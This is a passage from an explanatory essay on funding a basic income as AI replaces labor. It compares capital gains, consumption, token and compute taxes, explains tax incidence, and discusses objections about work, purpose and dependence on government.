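A higher tax rate gives her more reason to delay selling. Dynan and colleagues assume that delayed sales and the inheritance rule together cut the effective tax rate on capital gains to 9%. A higher rate would therefore raise much more money if that rule ended. Amodei suggests raising the capital gains tax but doesn't mention the rule.

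Even so, a capital gains tax couldn't pay for a basic income by itself. If Americans sold assets at a total gain of $1.5 trillion in a year, a tax rate ten percentage points higher would raise at most $150 billion, less than 5% of the cost. The gains would be much larger in an AI boom, but unreliable. Few people sell at a profit after a fall in share prices like the one in the autumn of 2026, and the government would still have to make the payments every month.

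Capital can also move abroad. Dynan and colleagues warn that if one country raises its taxes on capital and others don't, it will collect less revenue and lose more investment.

### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favor taxing consumption once AI has replaced much of human labor. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no say in the paper.

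A sales tax takes a share of AI company owners' wealth when they spend it. Suppose the tax is 25%, so goods that cost $80 now cost $100. A worker who earns $100 can buy $80 worth of goods, as if the government had taken 20% of her wage. An investor who sells $1 million of shares can buy only $800,000 worth of goods. Korinek and Lockwood show that a consumption tax at a constant rate has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. The tax on existing wealth would still raise money if wages disappeared. Since the consumption tax takes the same share whether people spend now or in ten years, it doesn't discourage them from saving and investing.

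Combining a consumption tax with a basic income helps the poor, although consumption taxes alone have a reputation for hurting them because they spend most of what they earn. Americans spend roughly $21 trillion a year on consumption, so a 15% tax on all of it would raise about $3.2 trillion if they didn't cut back.

| An adult's yearly spending before tax | Tax at 15% | Basic income | Gain or loss |
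|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 | +$9,000 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $300,000 | $45,000 | $12,000 | −$33,000 |

In practice the rate would have to be higher, because governments usually exempt things like rent and medical care. If half of all spending were exempt, the rate would be 30%. Retired people could fairly complain that they paid income tax on their savings and would now be taxed again when they spend them. A very rich owner who reinvests nearly everything would pay little tax for years, while their wealth and the power that comes with it kept growing.

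Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant future in which AI systems run much of the economy and use its output to expand themselves, so less and less of it reaches human buyers. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy. They compare the problem to a harvest, because taking more for people today leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4%.

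### Taxing AI use

Taxes on AI use are popular partly because they seem to fall on those who should pay, but the 3% token tax that Amodei suggested in 2025 would raise little. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models process, and AI companies often charge by the token.) On Anthropic's current revenue of about $68 billion a year, the tax would raise about $2 billion, less than $8 for each American adult. Funding a basic income of $1,000 a month this way would require AI companies to have a combined annual revenue of $106 trillion, more than three times the output of the United States.

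A more ambitious tax would have to be much higher, so its design would matter more. Anthropic mentions tokens, computing power and revenue as things the government could measure.

A fixed charge per token falls hardest on cheap models. If one model costs $1 per million tokens and another costs $20, a charge of 50 cents raises the first price by 50% and the second by 2.5%. A company could also reduce its tax by changing how its models divide up text, so that each token covered more of it. A tax on revenue avoids both problems, but officials would have to decide how much of the price of, for example, an accounting program is for its AI features. Computing power is easier to observe because it comes from large data centers full of specialized chips. But a tax on it would also apply to weather forecasting and medical research, and would discourage companies from building data centers.

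Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favor token taxes at the point of sale and think governments could enforce them with existing methods for overseeing computing power. A tax charged where the customer buys would cover a foreign company that sells to Americans. But a firm that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers wouldn't pay the tax, because it doesn't buy any tokens.

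Korinek and Lockwood would at first tax only private use of AI. A student would pay the tax on her chatbot, but an accounting firm would not pay it on the AI it uses for bookkeeping. Taxing business use can lead the firm to keep a slower and more expensive method, which makes the economy poorer. The government can collect the money later, when people buy what the firm produces. ITIF similarly objects that token and computing taxes would make useful technology more expensive to adopt.

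These are good arguments if the tax is only meant to raise money. But if the government wants to slow displacement, the tax is supposed to discourage firms from using AI, and taxing students' chatbots is useless. Supporters of a token tax often want it to do both, but a tax that kept firms from using AI would raise less money.

Marinescu proposes a "Digital Dividend", a modest cash payment to everyone, paid for by a tax on the digital sector. The government would raise the payment if jobs became scarce throughout the economy. Paying every adult $10 a month would cost about $32 billion a year. This would do little for anyone at first, but the government would already have everyone's payment details before a crisis. States' trouble with unemployment benefits in the pandemic suggests that this would be useful. The economist Betsey Stevenson compares such a dividend to Alaska's, with data, computing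 and centuries of shared investment in place of oil, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School.

### Who really pays a tax

A company that pays a tax can pass the cost on to somebody else. Economists call the question of who ends up worse off "tax incidence".

Suppose an AI company sells bookkeeping software for $1,000 a month, and the government taxes it $100 a month for each subscription. If accounting firms can't do without the software, the company can raise the price to $1,100 and lose nothing. If the firms can easily switch to something the tax doesn't cover, the company has to keep the price at $1,000 and is left with $900.

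Usually the two sides split the tax, and the side that can adjust more easily pays less of it. For a small tax, the buyers' share is roughly:

s ÷ (s + d)

Here, s is the percentage by which sellers cut supply when the price they receive falls by 1%, and d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price they pay rises by 1%. If s is 3 and d is 1, buyers bear three quarters of the tax. The price rises to $1,075, and the AI company keeps $975.

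The accounting firm can pass on its $75 by charging clients more or paying its staff less. A bookkeeper whose work competes with the software may benefit because replacing her has become more expensive, while one who uses the software to serve more clients may lose because equipping her costs more. So a tax that politicians present as a charge on AI companies might fall mainly on small businesses that need their accounts done.

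Anthropic writes in its research agenda that evidence on who would bear these taxes is lacking. AI companies could help supply it by offering randomly chosen customers slightly different prices. This would show how strongly buyers respond to price, which is half of what the formula requires. The results would be more credible if independent researchers ran the test, since Anthropic would benefit from a finding that its customers bear the tax.

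A tax on excess profit is hard to pass on to customers. If a company with few rivals already charges its most profitable price, the tax gives it no reason to charge more. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want governments to tax such profits heavily where they can identify them. Identifying them is difficult in AI, where a huge return may be partly a reward for a risky investment.

### Work and purpose

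Many people object to basic income because they think people need to work, whatever happens to their incomes. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* rejects any path that gives up on work and human contribution, or is even neutral about them. Most Americans seem to share this concern. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a future in which robots do almost every job better and more cheaply. About 67% thought it would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity, and 21% thought it would be mostly good. For income in such a world, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult.

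An experiment they also cite, conducted in a refugee camp, supports the majority view. Employment improved people's psychological well-being more than cash alone did, and two thirds of those with work were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

In a German study, however, people who had been unemployed for a long time became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, though they still had no job. The researchers think this was because retired people are no longer expected to work. Part of the pain of unemployment may therefore come from social norms, which could change if millions of people had no job through no fault of their own. Nobody knows how quickly that would happen, and it would be reckless to rely on it.

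The objection is persuasive against offering people only a basic income, but less so as a reason to refuse the payment, because withholding money doesn't create jobs. Unlike unemployment benefits, a basic income also lets people keep the full payment if they find paid work. The government could offer public jobs as well, for those who want them.

### Depending on the government

Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* describes a future in which people live off basic income, "hoping the payments aren't reduced." People whose labor nobody needs can't strike or move to another employer, as workers can. They have only their votes, and owners of AI companies would have enormous sums to spend on politics. Dynan and colleagues quote two writers who expect ordinary people to lose political power as they lose economic power.

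Supporters reply that a payment to every voter is hard to abolish, and point to Social Security. But Dynan and colleagues attribute much of that program's popularity to the belief that retirees earned their benefits by working, and nobody would believe this about a basic income. Alaska's dividend, a closer comparison, has survived, but the state has cut it sharply.

Shares that people own directly are harder to take away than government payments, but replacing a basic income would require a very large holding. At a payout of 4% a year, each adult would need $300,000 in shares to receive $12,000. Until they owned that much, people without jobs would have to rely on the government, and a cut in its payments would hurt them far more than the halving of Alaska's dividend hurt Alaskans, most of whom had other income.
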